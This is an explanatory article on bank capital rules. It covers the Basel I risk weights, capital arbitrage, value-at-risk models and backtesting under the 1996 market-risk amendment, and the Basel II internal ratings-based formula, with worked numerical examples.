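# Bank internal risk models under Basel II and the tightening of capital rules after 2008

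## What bank capital is and how the rules count it

Bank capital requirements set how much of a bank's funding must come from its shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. Losses fall on shareholders first, so more capital gives depositors and other lenders more protection. Since 1988 the main international rules have been the Basel accords, which scale the requirement to the riskiness of what a bank owns. From 1996, and more widely under the Basel II accord of 2004, supervisors let large banks measure that riskiness with their own statistical models. A bank whose models showed less risk could operate with less capital. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made letting banks use their own models one of the most disputed parts of financial regulation.

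### Funding, not a reserve

A bank's balance sheet lists its assets, such as loans, bonds, cash and buildings, and where the money for them came from. Most of that money is debt, chiefly deposits. The rest is capital, which consists of money from shareholders and profits that the bank has kept instead of paying out. Capital equals the value of the assets minus everything the bank owes (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013, *Bank capital and liquidity*). It has no repayment date, and dividends on it are optional, so a bank can lose some of it without defaulting.

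A capital rule governs a bank's mix of funding, and the bank can lend out every dollar its shareholders provide. Cash in the vault or at the central bank is an asset, and a rule that requires more of it does leave less to lend. Bankers and politicians often speak of banks "holding" capital as if it were cash. At a US Senate hearing in December 2023, Senator Tim Scott said a proposed rule would mean "more capital on the sidelines" and therefore fewer dollars to lend. *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig, 2024) treats this as a plain mistake about which side of the balance sheet the rule governs.

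Their own example shows why the difference matters. A bank with $100 billion of assets, $97 billion of deposits and $3 billion of capital loses $4 billion on its loans. It now has $96 billion of assets against $97 billion of debts, so it is insolvent, and would be even if $15 billion of its assets had been cash. If it had funded itself with $85 billion of deposits and $15 billion of capital, the same loss would have left it with $11 billion of capital and enough assets to repay every depositor.

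Cash solves a different problem, which is too many depositors wanting their money on the same day. A solvent bank can still fail this way because its loans will not come due for years. But the two problems make each other worse. Doubts about a bank's capital lead depositors to withdraw, and a bank that sells assets in a hurry to pay them takes losses that reduce its capital. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in a run in March 2023, had unacknowledged losses larger than its capital, according to Admati and Hellwig.

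Banks hold capital to absorb unexpected losses, because the interest they charge should already cover the expected ones. Suppose a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to repay nothing. It can recover the £5 by charging a little over 5% interest on every loan. If fifteen people default instead, the bank needs capital to absorb the extra losses. Farag and colleagues point out that such losses are by nature hard to predict. This is a problem for every method of setting capital by risk.

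### Why owners want less of it than everyone else does

Admati and Hellwig report that healthy companies outside finance rarely fund less than 25% of their assets with shareholders' money, though no rule requires them to use that much. Banks typically fund much less than 10% of their assets that way.

Part of the reason is limited liability, which means shareholders can lose only what they put in. If the bank with $3 billion of capital makes a bet that gains or loses $10 billion with equal odds, the bet's average profit is zero. But the shareholders gain $10 billion if it succeeds and lose only $3 billion if it fails, so their average profit is $3.5 billion. The bank's lenders bear the other $7 billion of the loss. With $15 billion of capital, the shareholders would bear the whole loss and have no reason to make the bet.

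Lenders to an ordinary company would anticipate this and charge higher interest. Depositors mostly do not, because the state insures their deposits, and larger lenders may expect a government to rescue a big bank before they lose anything. A bank can therefore borrow cheaply even when it has little capital. Farag and colleagues describe the result as a cost that banks impose on taxpayers, and give it as the main reason for regulating capital.

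Bankers reply that capital is expensive because shareholders demand higher returns than depositors do. Admati and Hellwig answer that shareholders demand those returns because a thin layer of capital bears nearly all the risk. If the same risk is spread over more capital, each dollar of capital is safer and shareholders require a lower return on it. They argue that debt looks cheap to the bank largely because somebody else pays part of its cost.

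They campaign for much higher requirements, but the evidence on the transition to them is less favourable to their case. A working group of the Basel Committee, the body behind the accords, reviewed more than 130 research papers. Its report, *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), concluded that banks short of capital tend to cut lending when new capital is costly to raise, and that this may have hurt parts of the US and Japanese economies in the downturns of the 1990s. This is a reason not to make banks find capital in a slump, but it doesn't show that a bank that already has plenty is costly to run.

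### Risk weights and the capital ratio

The simplest rule would require the same capital against every asset. Regulators have used such rules, and a version of them, the leverage ratio, returned after 2008. Their weakness is that they require as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a property speculator. Hinterschweiger, Neumann and Saporta (2018), in *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation*, compare British and German banks in 1930. The two systems looked about equally safe on a plain ratio of capital to total assets. With liquid assets excluded from the total, the British banks were almost a quarter better capitalised, and Germany had a banking crisis in 1931. Two countries in one year are weak evidence, but US regulators later saw a related problem. In the early 1980s, when they still used plain ratios, banks' holdings of safe, liquid assets declined, and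 the regulators suspected that the rule was partly to blame.

A risk weight is the percentage by which the rules multiply an asset before requiring capital against it. Adding up the results gives risk-weighted assets, or RWA:

- RWA = the sum of (each exposure × its risk weight)
- capital ratio = capital ÷ RWA
- RWA density = RWA ÷ total assets, which is the bank's average risk weight

Consider an invented bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5, first under one set of weights and then under a lower one.

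| Asset | Amount | First weight | RWA | Lower weight | RWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks | 10 | 20% | 2 | 20% | 2 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20% | 8 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 | 70% | 28 |
| Total | 100 | | 62 | | 38 |
| Capital ratio (capital of 5) | | | 8.1% | | 13.2% |

The density falls from 62% to 38% and the capital ratio rises by five percentage points, although the bank has the same borrowers and the same shareholders' money as before. A loss of more than 5 would still ruin it. But if the legal minimum is 8%, the bank now needs capital of only about 3. It can pay the other 2 to its shareholders and still comply, and then a loss of just over 3 would ruin it.

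Multiplying the capital ratio by the density gives capital as a share of total assets (here 5% either way). A bank can therefore improve its ratio by adding capital or lowering its density, and an outsider cannot tell which from the ratio alone. If the mortgages are as safe as a 20% weight implies, the 13.2% ratio describes the bank better. But Arnal and Lannoo (2026) stress in *Do Not Blame Basel* that when two banks arrive at different weights for broadly similar loans, one can look better capitalised without being better able to absorb losses.

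Capital is the numerator of the ratio, and regulators now put most weight on common equity tier 1 (CET1), which is essentially ordinary shares and retained earnings. The first international rules defined capital more broadly.

### The 1988 accord

Those rules came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a standing group of central banks and bank supervisors formed in 1974 that meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. In 1988 its members came from twelve countries. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by Poland's financial supervisor, KNF.

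Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee decides by consensus and has no supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force. Members commit to writing its standards into their own law and may go further, since the standards are minimums. Banks are bound only by the domestic version. In the United States, for instance, four federal agencies adopted the 1988 accord through their own rules a year later, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. This arrangement left room for delay and local variation, but more than 100 countries had adopted the accord by the late 1990s, as Cornford (2008) records in *Basel 2 at a Time of Financial Peril*.

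The accord, now known as Basel I, had two aims: sounder banks, and fairer competition between banks of different countries. American and European banks complained in the 1980s that Japanese rivals operated under laxer rules. In the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the members agreed that international banks should have capital of at least 8% of RWA by the end of 1992. The main weights were these:

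| Weight | Main assets |
|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; loans to governments and central banks in the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries |
| 20% | Loans to banks in OECD countries, and loans of up to a year to banks elsewhere |
| 50% | Loans fully secured by a mortgage on a home |
| 100% | Loans to companies, and nearly everything else |

National authorities could also use a 10% weight for some public bodies. A loan of 100 to a company required capital of 8, a mortgage of 100 required 4, and a loan to the US or Italian government required none.

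Only half of the 8% had to be core capital, meaning shares and disclosed reserves. The other half could include subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other debts. The Committee acknowledged that this debt absorbs losses only in liquidation but still allowed a limited amount of it. Under the first set of weights, the invented bank above would need core capital of about 2.5 on assets of 100.

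The average capital ratio among major banks in the Committee's countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Jackson and colleagues were cautious about the cause because investors were also pressing banks to raise their ratios, but they judged that the accord had led at least the weaker banks to do so.

### What a flat weight for companies led to

The Basel Committee deliberately kept the risk weights simple and conceded that they rested on "broad-brush judgements". The broadest was the single 100% weight for private companies, which treated a blue-chip manufacturer and a struggling retailer as equally risky.

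Credit rating agencies grade companies by how likely they are to repay, and BBB is one grade better than BB. Suppose that a loan of 100 to a BBB company earns a bank 1 a year after funding costs and expected losses, and that the same loan to a BB company earns 2, because riskier borrowers pay more. Both loans require capital of 8, so the safer one returns 12.5% a year on that capital and the riskier one 25%. A bank that replaces the safer loan with the riskier one doubles its return without changing its reported capital ratio. Jackson and colleagues call this cherry-picking and describe it as the oldest form of capital arbitrage, the practice of exploiting gaps between a rule's measure of risk and the actual risk. The extra profit comes immediately, but Cornford adds that the losses on the riskier loans would probably take time to appear.

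The same flat weight made very safe company loans unattractive to keep, because banks thought they needed less than 8% capital. Banks could lower the requirement through securitisation. Suppose a bank moves $100 million of good loans to a separate legal company, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. To reassure the investors, the bank promises to cover the first $3 million of losses. The US version of the rules required a dollar of capital for each dollar promised, so the requirement on the loans fell from $8 million to $3 million. But if loans of this quality seldom lose more than 3%, the bank still bears nearly all the risk. Some banks had the separate company make the loans in the first place. Because the bank had never owned the loans, its promise then counted as an ordinary exposure, which required 8% capital, or $240,000 on $3 million.

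By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, excluding mortgages. That equalled about a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average, and close to half at several of them. The total, from Federal Reserve staff, is a rough gauge of arbitrage, because banks also securitise loans to get cheaper or more varied funding. There is even less evidence on the simpler manoeuvre of shifting towards riskier borrowers. Jackson and colleagues found the few studies of it inconclusive, largely because outsiders could not measure the risk. They still wrote that, for some large banks, arbitrage was undermining the "meaningfulness" of the reported ratios. Hinterschweiger and colleagues, writing at the Bank of England two decades later, agree that Basel I had become inadequate by 2000.

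### Rulebook or model

Basel I was an early standardised approach, in which the rulebook sets the weights. It could be made less crude by adding finer classes to the rulebook or by letting banks use what they knew about their own borrowers and positions. The Committee began letting banks use this knowledge for trading losses, through a measure called value at risk, and later for loans, through the internal ratings-based approach of Basel II.

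A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use an internal model for this purpose. It has to prove to the supervisor that its data are sound and that its staff can model the risk competently. Once the supervisor has approved the method, the bank can use its own estimates in the regulatory calculation, within limits set by the rules.

Supervisors can re-examine a model after approving it, and the results suggest that a first approval may leave many problems unresolved. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank reviewed internal models that euro-area banks were already using. According to Arnal and Lannoo, it issued more than 5,000 findings, and the review added about €275 billion to the banks' RWA, an increase of about 12% for the models it covered.

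## 1993–1998: Banks' own models for trading losses

The 1988 accord required capital only against the risk that borrowers would not repay. By the early 1990s large banks also traded bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price), and they could lose heavily when prices moved even if nobody defaulted. Regulators call this market risk. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed covering it with fixed charges. In 1996 it adopted the first Basel rule under which a bank's own model determined how much capital it needed.

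### From fixed charges to internal models

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Treatment of Market Risks* (1993) proposed capital charges on banks' open positions in bonds, shares and foreign currencies. Bonds and shares each carried one charge for movements in the whole market and another for specific risk, meaning trouble at the company or government that issued the security. The Reserve Bank of Australia tested the charges on real and randomly generated portfolios. Its study, *The Supervisory Treatment of Banks' Market Risk* (1994), found them conservative compared with past price changes. Riskier bond and currency portfolios attracted higher charges, as intended, though the link was weaker for shares.

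Large banks complained that the charges gave too little credit for diversification and no reward for better risk measurement. They also objected that they would have to calculate everything twice, once for themselves and once for the regulator. Susan Krause, a senior US bank regulator, recalled the banks' verdict in American Banker's *Basel Committee Drops Formula Approach to Weighing Market Risk*: "too crude and it overstates our risk in many ways."

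In late 1994 the Basel Committee tested the alternative that the banks wanted. Fifteen banks ran the same portfolio of about 350 positions through their own models, for the same date and with the same definition of risk. Their answers differed widely, partly because some banks misread the portfolio or handled options differently. After the Committee corrected for this, only slightly over half of the answers fell within a close range. Some banks had used a few months of past prices and others several years. The Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) nevertheless described the results as "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead, which was generous given how much the answers still differed.

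The Committee adopted the Market Risk Amendment in January 1996, to take effect by the end of 1997. A bank could use its own model if its supervisor approved, and otherwise used a standardised approach based on the 1993 plan. A bank using its own model also had to have a risk-control unit independent of its traders, run regular stress tests, and use the model in running its business. US regulators left out the standardised approach and required every bank whose trading positions exceeded $1 billion or 10% of its assets to use its own model. Only seventeen commercial banks exceeded either threshold at the end of 1996, but they held nearly 98% of the trading positions of all US commercial banks (Hendricks and Hirtle, *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, 1997).

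### How the model produced a requirement

The models estimated value at risk, or VaR: the trading loss that a bank should stay within, with a stated probability, over a stated period. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) fixed the probability at 99% and the period at ten trading days. For a bank that started from a one-day figure, the calculation ran as follows:

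1. The bank takes the positions it has at the end of the day and works out what they would gain or lose under price movements like those of the past year or longer. The simplest method replays each past day's movements on today's positions.
2. It finds the loss that only 1% of these outcomes exceed. With 250 past days, this is roughly the third-worst result. Suppose it is 10 million.
3. It multiplies by the square root of ten, about 3.16, to get from one day to ten. The ten-day VaR is 31.6 million.
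4. It averages the ten-day VaR over the last 60 business days and multiplies the average by at least 3. If VaR has been steady, the result is about 95 million.

The requirement is the larger of two amounts:

- yesterday's ten-day VaR
- the multiplier × the average ten-day VaR of the last 60 business days

Yesterday's figure matters only if VaR has suddenly risen to more than three times its recent average, which Hendricks and Hirtle thought would rarely, if ever, happen. To combine the result with the rules for loans, the bank multiplies it by 12.5 and adds the product to its RWA. The 95 million becomes about 1.19 billion of RWA, and the 8% capital requirement on that amount is again 95 million.

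The square root in the third step is correct if each day's price changes are independent of the last day's and equally variable. When bad days tend to follow one another, ten-day losses can be much larger than this method estimates. It also works poorly for options, whose value can change out of proportion to the price of the underlying asset. The Committee wanted banks to model a ten-day price shock to options directly but let them use the square-root method for a time.

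### Why the multiplier was three

The multiplier was the most disputed part of the rule. Some critics said that a bank with a demonstrably accurate model should face a multiplier of one. Hendricks and Hirtle, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, answered that even a perfect ten-day VaR would be too little capital. A bank that held exactly that amount should expect its losses to exceed it in 1% of ten-day periods, or about once every four years.

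The Committee also pointed to known weaknesses in the models. Extreme price movements happen more often than the usual bell curve implies, volatility can change abruptly, and a model that uses end-of-day positions misses trading during the day. Nobody could have checked estimates at a stricter percentile, such as 99.999%, because such losses are so rare. Using one instead of a multiplier would have looked more scientific, but Hendricks and Hirtle warned of "a false sense of precision".

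None of this implies a multiplier of exactly three. Hendricks and Hirtle mention stress tests and comparisons with banks' actual results as support for it. Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official, wrote that regulators had set the multiplier "arbitrarily" (Parkinson (1998), in *Commentary*). Under the square-root rule, tripling the ten-day figure is equivalent to extending the horizon to 90 trading days, at least a plausible time for a bank in trouble to sell its positions or raise money.

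The banks lost that argument but won another, over how to combine risks. In 1995 the Committee had planned to make them calculate VaR separately for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities and then add the four figures, as if the worst losses in all four happened at once. It feared that correlations estimated in normal times would not hold in a crisis. The final rule let banks use their own estimates of how the four moved together. At BankAmerica in 1996, for example, average daily VaR was $42 million if the categories all moved together and $18 million if they were unrelated.

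The Basel Committee was stricter about specific risk at first. Banks had offered little evidence that their models captured it for bonds, so a modelled charge could not fall below half the standardised one. *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* replaced that floor in September 1997, after which modelled specific risk carried a multiplier of four. Even under the standardised charge, an investment-grade company bond held for trading required only 1.6% capital for specific risk, plus the modelled charge for general market movements, compared with 8% under the old rules. Hendricks and Hirtle estimated from a few large banks' published figures that the charge for general market risk would raise those banks' total required capital by between 1.5% and 7.5%. They thought the lower charges on specific risk might leave some banks needing less capital than before.

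### Backtesting

Since a bank with a lower VaR needed less capital, supervisors wanted a check on the model. Each day the bank compared its one-day VaR with the next day's trading result, and every loss larger than VaR counted as an exception. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sorted the yearly count into three zones. The table applies the framework's multipliers to the example above.

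| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital in the example (millions) | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 95 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 108 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 111 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 115 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 119 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 122 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 126 | below 0.1% |

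In the yellow zone, the multiplier rose unless the bank could show that its model was sound and that it had been unlucky. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic except in extraordinary market upheavals. The supervisor could also withdraw permission to use the model.

The test catches gross errors, such as a system that misreports the positions of an overseas office, but it is much worse at catching moderate ones. By the Committee's figures, a model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should falls in the green zone 44% of the time, and one that produces them three times as often does so 13% of the time. If trading results follow a bell curve, the second model's VaR is about a fifth too low. A bank using that model would face a multiplier averaging about 3.6, which would offset most of the capital reduction caused by the low VaR. This calculation relies on the bell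 curve, an assumption the Committee had warned against.

The count also assumes that each day's result is independent, although exceptions tend to cluster when markets are in turmoil. The capital requirement uses ten-day VaR, but the count tests one-day VaR because a year has only about 26 separate ten-day periods, which would reveal almost nothing. The count treats a loss slightly above VaR the same as one fifty times VaR. A supervisor could consider the size of losses in the yellow zone, but a bank with one enormous loss in an otherwise quiet year stayed in the green zone.

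Such a test doesn't help if positions are missing from the model. Parkinson, who wrote that VaR and risk "are hardly the same thing", asked whether a VaR rule would have saved Barings, the British bank that a rogue trader ruined in 1995. He answered "Clearly not", because the trader had hidden the fatal positions from everyone who might have measured them.

### Rare losses and calm years

A 99% VaR marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins but does not measure how bad those outcomes are. Suppose two banks each lose no more than 10 million on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day, the first loses 12 million and the second loses 500 million. Both report a VaR of 10 million, need about 95 million of capital and can expect the same number of exceptions, even though the second bank's 500 million loss is about five times its required capital.

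A trader can exploit this by selling protection against rare events. A position that earns a little on 199 days out of 200 and loses 500 million on the other has a VaR of zero if the bank holds it alone, because the loss is too rare to reach the 1% mark. Multiplying that VaR by three still gives zero. Parkinson had a related worry that a uniform multiplier might steer banks towards assets that are hard to sell in a crisis, such as emerging-market debt, for which three times VaR could be too little. Regulators later replaced VaR with expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond the percentile.

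The second weakness is that VaR is estimated from past data, so it falls after a calm period. If markets become half as volatile for a year, VaR roughly halves, and the bank in the example needs about 47 million of capital instead of 95 million for the same positions. Alternatively, the bank can double its positions without needing more capital than before. When volatility returns, the losses are large relative to the capital, and the requirement rises while the bank is losing money.

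In 1995 the Committee warned that a short history could give "a very low measure of risk" after an unusually long stable period, and it set the minimum history at one year partly for that reason. But a calm period can last longer than a year, as it did before the trading losses of 2007–2008. The Committee had also considered making banks calculate VaR from both a long and a short history and use the higher figure. It dropped the idea after consultation because it concluded that the costs generally outweighed the benefits.

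### Letting banks name their own limit

Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, proposed that regulators stop prescribing how to measure trading risk. Under their pre-commitment approach, a bank would announce the most it expected to lose on trading over the next three or six months and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would face a penalty. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for public comment on the plan and suggested fines, higher capital requirements or limits on trading as penalties. It argued that nobody could estimate a 99% loss very precisely, and that the important question was whether a bank could contain its losses once they began, which its managers knew more about than any regulator did.

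The size of the penalty decides how cautious the bank will be. Suppose a bank pays a fine of *f* for each dollar by which its losses exceed its commitment, and that a dollar of capital costs it *c* over the period. Committing one more dollar costs *c* and saves *f* whenever a breach occurs. The bank therefore raises its commitment until

- *c* = *f* × probability of a breach

If a bank is fined a dollar for each dollar of loss beyond its committed capital, a bank whose capital costs 1% a quarter will accept a 1% chance of a breach, and one whose capital costs 3% will accept a 3% chance. The regulator would have to fine them at different rates to make them equally safe, but it cannot observe what capital costs a particular bank or how profitable its trading opportunities are. According to Parkinson, Kupiec and O'Brien came to accept that a single schedule of fines would not work.

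They also conceded that the penalty might not deter a weak bank, because it follows a large loss and an insolvent bank cannot pay it. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, analysed how the scheme would interact with deposit insurance, which already gives such a bank reason to gamble. The Federal Reserve Board wanted the right to suspend penalties during extreme market turmoil, but it recognised that banks expecting a waiver might commit too little capital.

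Ten large banks tried pre-commitment from October 1996 to September 1997, on the assumption that a bank that breached its limit would have to disclose it publicly. None did so, and most had committed significantly less capital than the 1996 rule would have required. Considine (1998), in *Pilot Exercise*, reported the banks' conclusion that pre-commitment was a viable alternative and that the rule's multiplier of three was excessive. The trial could not support either claim because, as Parkinson pointed out, no bank had made a trading loss in any of the four quarters, so a commitment of zero would also have passed.

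By October 1998 the Basel Committee was not actively considering the pre-commitment plan. Parkinson favoured a compromise in which a bank could choose an amount of capital below three times VaR, subject to a floor. If its losses exceeded that amount, the bank would return to the ordinary rule with a higher multiplier. Regulators did not adopt pre-commitment for trading, but Cornford records that some bankers later proposed it for loans as well.

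## 1999–2006: How Basel II let banks estimate their own loan risk

The 1996 rule covered trading, but most banks stood to lose far more on their loans. In June 1999 the Basel Committee proposed a replacement for the 1988 accord in *A new capital adequacy framework* (1999). Most banks would follow a revised set of standard rules, while some sophisticated banks could use the grades they already gave their borrowers. The Committee suggested that these banks might later use statistical models of their whole loan portfolios. It published two more drafts, in 2001 and 2003, and adopted Basel II in June 2004. The new accord let banks estimate how likely their borrowers were to default and, in many cases, how much the banks would lose if they did, but the Committee set the formula that turned those estimates into capital requirements.

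### Why supervisors delegated the estimates

The Committee could have replaced Basel I's single weight for company loans with many finer ones, but banks had quickly found the gaps in the old rules. William McDonough, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said in 1998 that capital rules had to work "in a world of diversity and near-constant change". Hinterschweiger and colleagues quote his summary of a conference whose participants expected regulation to rely less on specific rules and more on general principles. Ward (2002), in *The Supervisory Approach*, criticised this shift but clearly explained the reasoning behind it, which was that rules for a complex world are hard to write and go out of date as the world changes.

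Banks also had information that regulators lacked, such as long-term customers' payment records and the banks' own history of recovering bad debts. Some large banks had begun to build such information into credit models, and Hinterschweiger and colleagues describe Basel II as an attempt to copy the best of this practice. The Basel Committee counted stronger risk management among the accord's major benefits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, predicted in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007) that risk-based requirements would greatly reduce banks' ability to game the rules and would make the capital ratio a better sign of solvency, but it acknowledged that these benefits were easier to describe than to measure.

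According to GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals*, many of the more sophisticated banks ultimately hoped that regulators would accept full credit models, as they had accepted models for trading. These models also estimate how likely borrowers are to default together. The Committee refused, citing concerns about reliability, validation, comparability between banks and fair competition, but left open the possibility of going further once those concerns were addressed.

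The Committee wanted to keep the total capital requirement across all banks broadly unchanged while giving banks an incentive to adopt the advanced methods. These aims conflicted because, if the biggest banks adopted those methods and each needed less capital as a result, the total would fall unless other banks needed more. The Committee's remedy was a scaling factor, a single number by which banks would multiply the RWA from the formula. In 2004, the Committee's best estimate of this number was 1.06.

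### Three pillars and a choice of methods

Basel II had three parts, called pillars. Pillar 1 set the minimum capital requirements. It kept the 8% ratio and the 1996 trading rules, changed the treatment of loans, and added a requirement for operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Under Pillar 2, supervisors reviewed each bank's own assessment of its capital needs and could demand more than the minimum. Pillar 3 required banks to publish information about their risks so that investors could judge them.

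For loans, a bank used either the standardised approach or one of two versions of the internal ratings-based approach (IRB). The IRB versions used three estimates:

- probability of default (PD): the share of borrowers in a grade who default within a year
- loss given default (LGD): the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover from a borrower who defaults
- exposure at default (EAD): the amount the borrower owes at that point, including anything further drawn from a credit line

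The table shows who supplied each one for loans to companies, banks and governments.

| | Standardised | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | None; the rulebook sets the risk weight, often from a rating agency's grade | Bank | Bank |
| LGD | None | Rulebook (45% for an ordinary unsecured loan) | Bank |
| EAD | Rulebook | Rulebook | Bank |

Retail loans, such as mortgages and credit cards, had no foundation version. Every bank that used IRB for them estimated all three numbers itself.

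The difference between the foundation and advanced approaches could be large. For a loan to a big company with a PD of 1% and a term of two and a half years, the foundation approach uses the rulebook's LGD of 45%, which gives a risk weight of 92%. If a bank on the advanced approach estimates an LGD of 30%, the risk weight is 62%. US regulators planned to require their largest banks to use the advanced approach and did not offer the foundation approach.

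The standardised approach had more risk categories than Basel I. A loan to a company rated AA− or better had a weight of 20%, and one to a company rated below BB− had a weight of 150%. The weight on an ordinary home mortgage fell from 50% to 35%. But an unrated company had a weight of 100%, so a company rated below BB− could get a lower weight by giving up its rating. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) pointed this out while the rules were still in draft.

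### How the formula works

For a retail loan that is not in default, the IRB formula is:

- K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−R)) − PD]
- risk weight = 12.5 × K

K is the capital required per unit of exposure. Multiplying K by 12.5 (1 divided by 8%) converts it to a risk weight. N(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one is below x, and N⁻¹ is its inverse. R, the asset correlation, measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on a shared factor.

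The mathematics comes from a model of company default that Robert Merton published in 1974 and Oldrich Vasicek extended to whole loan portfolios. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) goes through it term by term:

1. A borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls below a threshold within a year. The change in value follows a bell curve, so the PD fixes the threshold. For a PD of 1%, it lies 2.33 standard deviations below the average.
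2. The change in value has two parts. One is a common factor, roughly the state of the economy, which affects every borrower. The other is the borrower's own luck. The change equals √R times the common factor plus √(1−R) times the luck.
3. The Committee sets the common factor at a value so bad that a worse one should occur only once in a thousand years. That is 3.09 standard deviations below average, and it is where the 0.999 comes from.
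4. With the economy in that state, a borrower needs less bad luck of its own to default. The N(…) term gives the new, higher probability.
5. Multiplying that probability by LGD gives the loss in the terrible year. The formula then subtracts the expected loss, PD × LGD, which capital is not meant to cover.

This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is only one common factor, so the model does not separately account for a regional slump or the collapse of a single industry. The second is that the portfolio consists of a very large number of small loans. With 10,000 small mortgages, individual bad luck averages out and the share of borrowers who default is very close to the probability in step 4, but with ten large loans the share could be far higher.

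The Committee adopted these assumptions because it wanted the capital for a loan to depend on that loan alone. Taking account of each bank's whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The economist Michael Gordy had shown that essentially only models with a single factor and a finely divided portfolio meet this condition. The Committee said that its choice did not imply a preference for this model over others. As a result, a bank with all its mortgages in one town needs the same capital for each mortgage as a bank that lends across a continent. The Committee set the formula for well-diversified banks and left the others to be dealt with under Pillar 2.

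The Basel Committee also conceded that protection against a once-in-a-thousand-years loss "might seem rather high". It chose that level partly because regulators still counted some subordinated debt as capital, though such debt absorbs losses less well than shareholders' money. The Committee also wanted a margin for errors in the banks' estimates and in the model. The 99.9% standard therefore includes a safety margin and is not based on a measured rate of bank failure.

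For companies, R ranged from 12% for the riskiest borrowers to 24% for the safest, with lower values for small firms. Longer loans to companies also required more capital. For mortgages, R was always 15%.

### One mortgage, many possible weights

Take a mortgage of 100,000 with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 20%.

- The default threshold, N⁻¹(0.01), is −2.33.
- The terrible year adds √0.15 × 3.09, or 1.20, which gives −1.13.
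- Dividing by √0.85 gives −1.23, and N(−1.23) is about 11%.
- Subtracting the 1% in the PD leaves 10%, and multiplying by the LGD gives a K of 2%.

In the terrible year, about 11% of such borrowers default instead of 1%, and the bank loses a fifth of what each defaulter owes. The risk weight is 25%. The next table compares it with those from other estimates and rules, before the 1.06 scaling factor.

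| Rule | PD | LGD | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | – | – | 50% | 4,000 |
| Basel II standardised | – | – | 35% | 2,800 |
| IRB | 2% | 20% | 39% | 3,130 |
| IRB | 1% | 20% | 25% | 2,000 |
| IRB | 0.5% | 20% | 16% | 1,250 |
| IRB | 0.5% | 10% | 8% | 620 |

The bank itself estimates both the probability of default (PD) and the loss given default (LGD). Lowering the PD estimate from 1% to 0.5%, a difference of five defaults a year among a thousand borrowers, reduces its capital requirement by almost two-fifths. Halving the LGD estimate halves the requirement.

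A few years of data cannot settle a disagreement that small. Under the formula's own assumptions, a large pool of mortgages with a true PD of 1% will have a default rate below 0.6% in half of all years, because a few bad years account for much of the average. A bank whose records cover only ordinary years could therefore estimate a PD close to 0.6% in good faith, which would give it a risk weight of about 17% instead of 25%. Supervisors could check a trading model against about 250 daily results a year, but for a one-year PD they get only one new default rate a year for each grade, and a recession affects all the grades at once.

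*The Sub-prime Crisis* (Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson, 2008) says the approach "comes close to letting banks set their own Pillar 1 capital". This slightly overstates banks' freedom, since they could not change the formula, the correlation or the 99.9% confidence level. But those fixed parts did not correct a PD or LGD estimate that was too low. Researchers later tested whether banks used their control over these estimates to understate their risks.

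### Approval, use and temporary floors

A bank needed its supervisor's explicit approval to use IRB. The Basel Committee's *The First Pillar* set minimum standards for the bank's data and rating system, and each national supervisor devised its own procedure for checking that banks met them. The bank normally had to show that it had used a broadly suitable rating system for at least three years before it qualified.

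A bank also had to use its ratings in its own business, such as when approving loans and managing risk. A bank that understated probabilities of default (PDs) to save capital would also mislead its own loan officers. This is a sensible check on deliberate manipulation, but it gives no protection when everyone at the bank believes an optimistic estimate, which is more likely after several good years.

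The Committee normally required at least five years of data, but during the first three years of the new regime, supervisors could accept less for default probabilities under the foundation approach and for estimates on retail loans. The minimum started at two years and rose by one year annually. Supervisors could also relax the requirement that banks use their rating systems for three years before joining. These concessions let more banks join at the start, but a bank that joined at the end of 2006 could rely on defaults from only 2005 and 2006.

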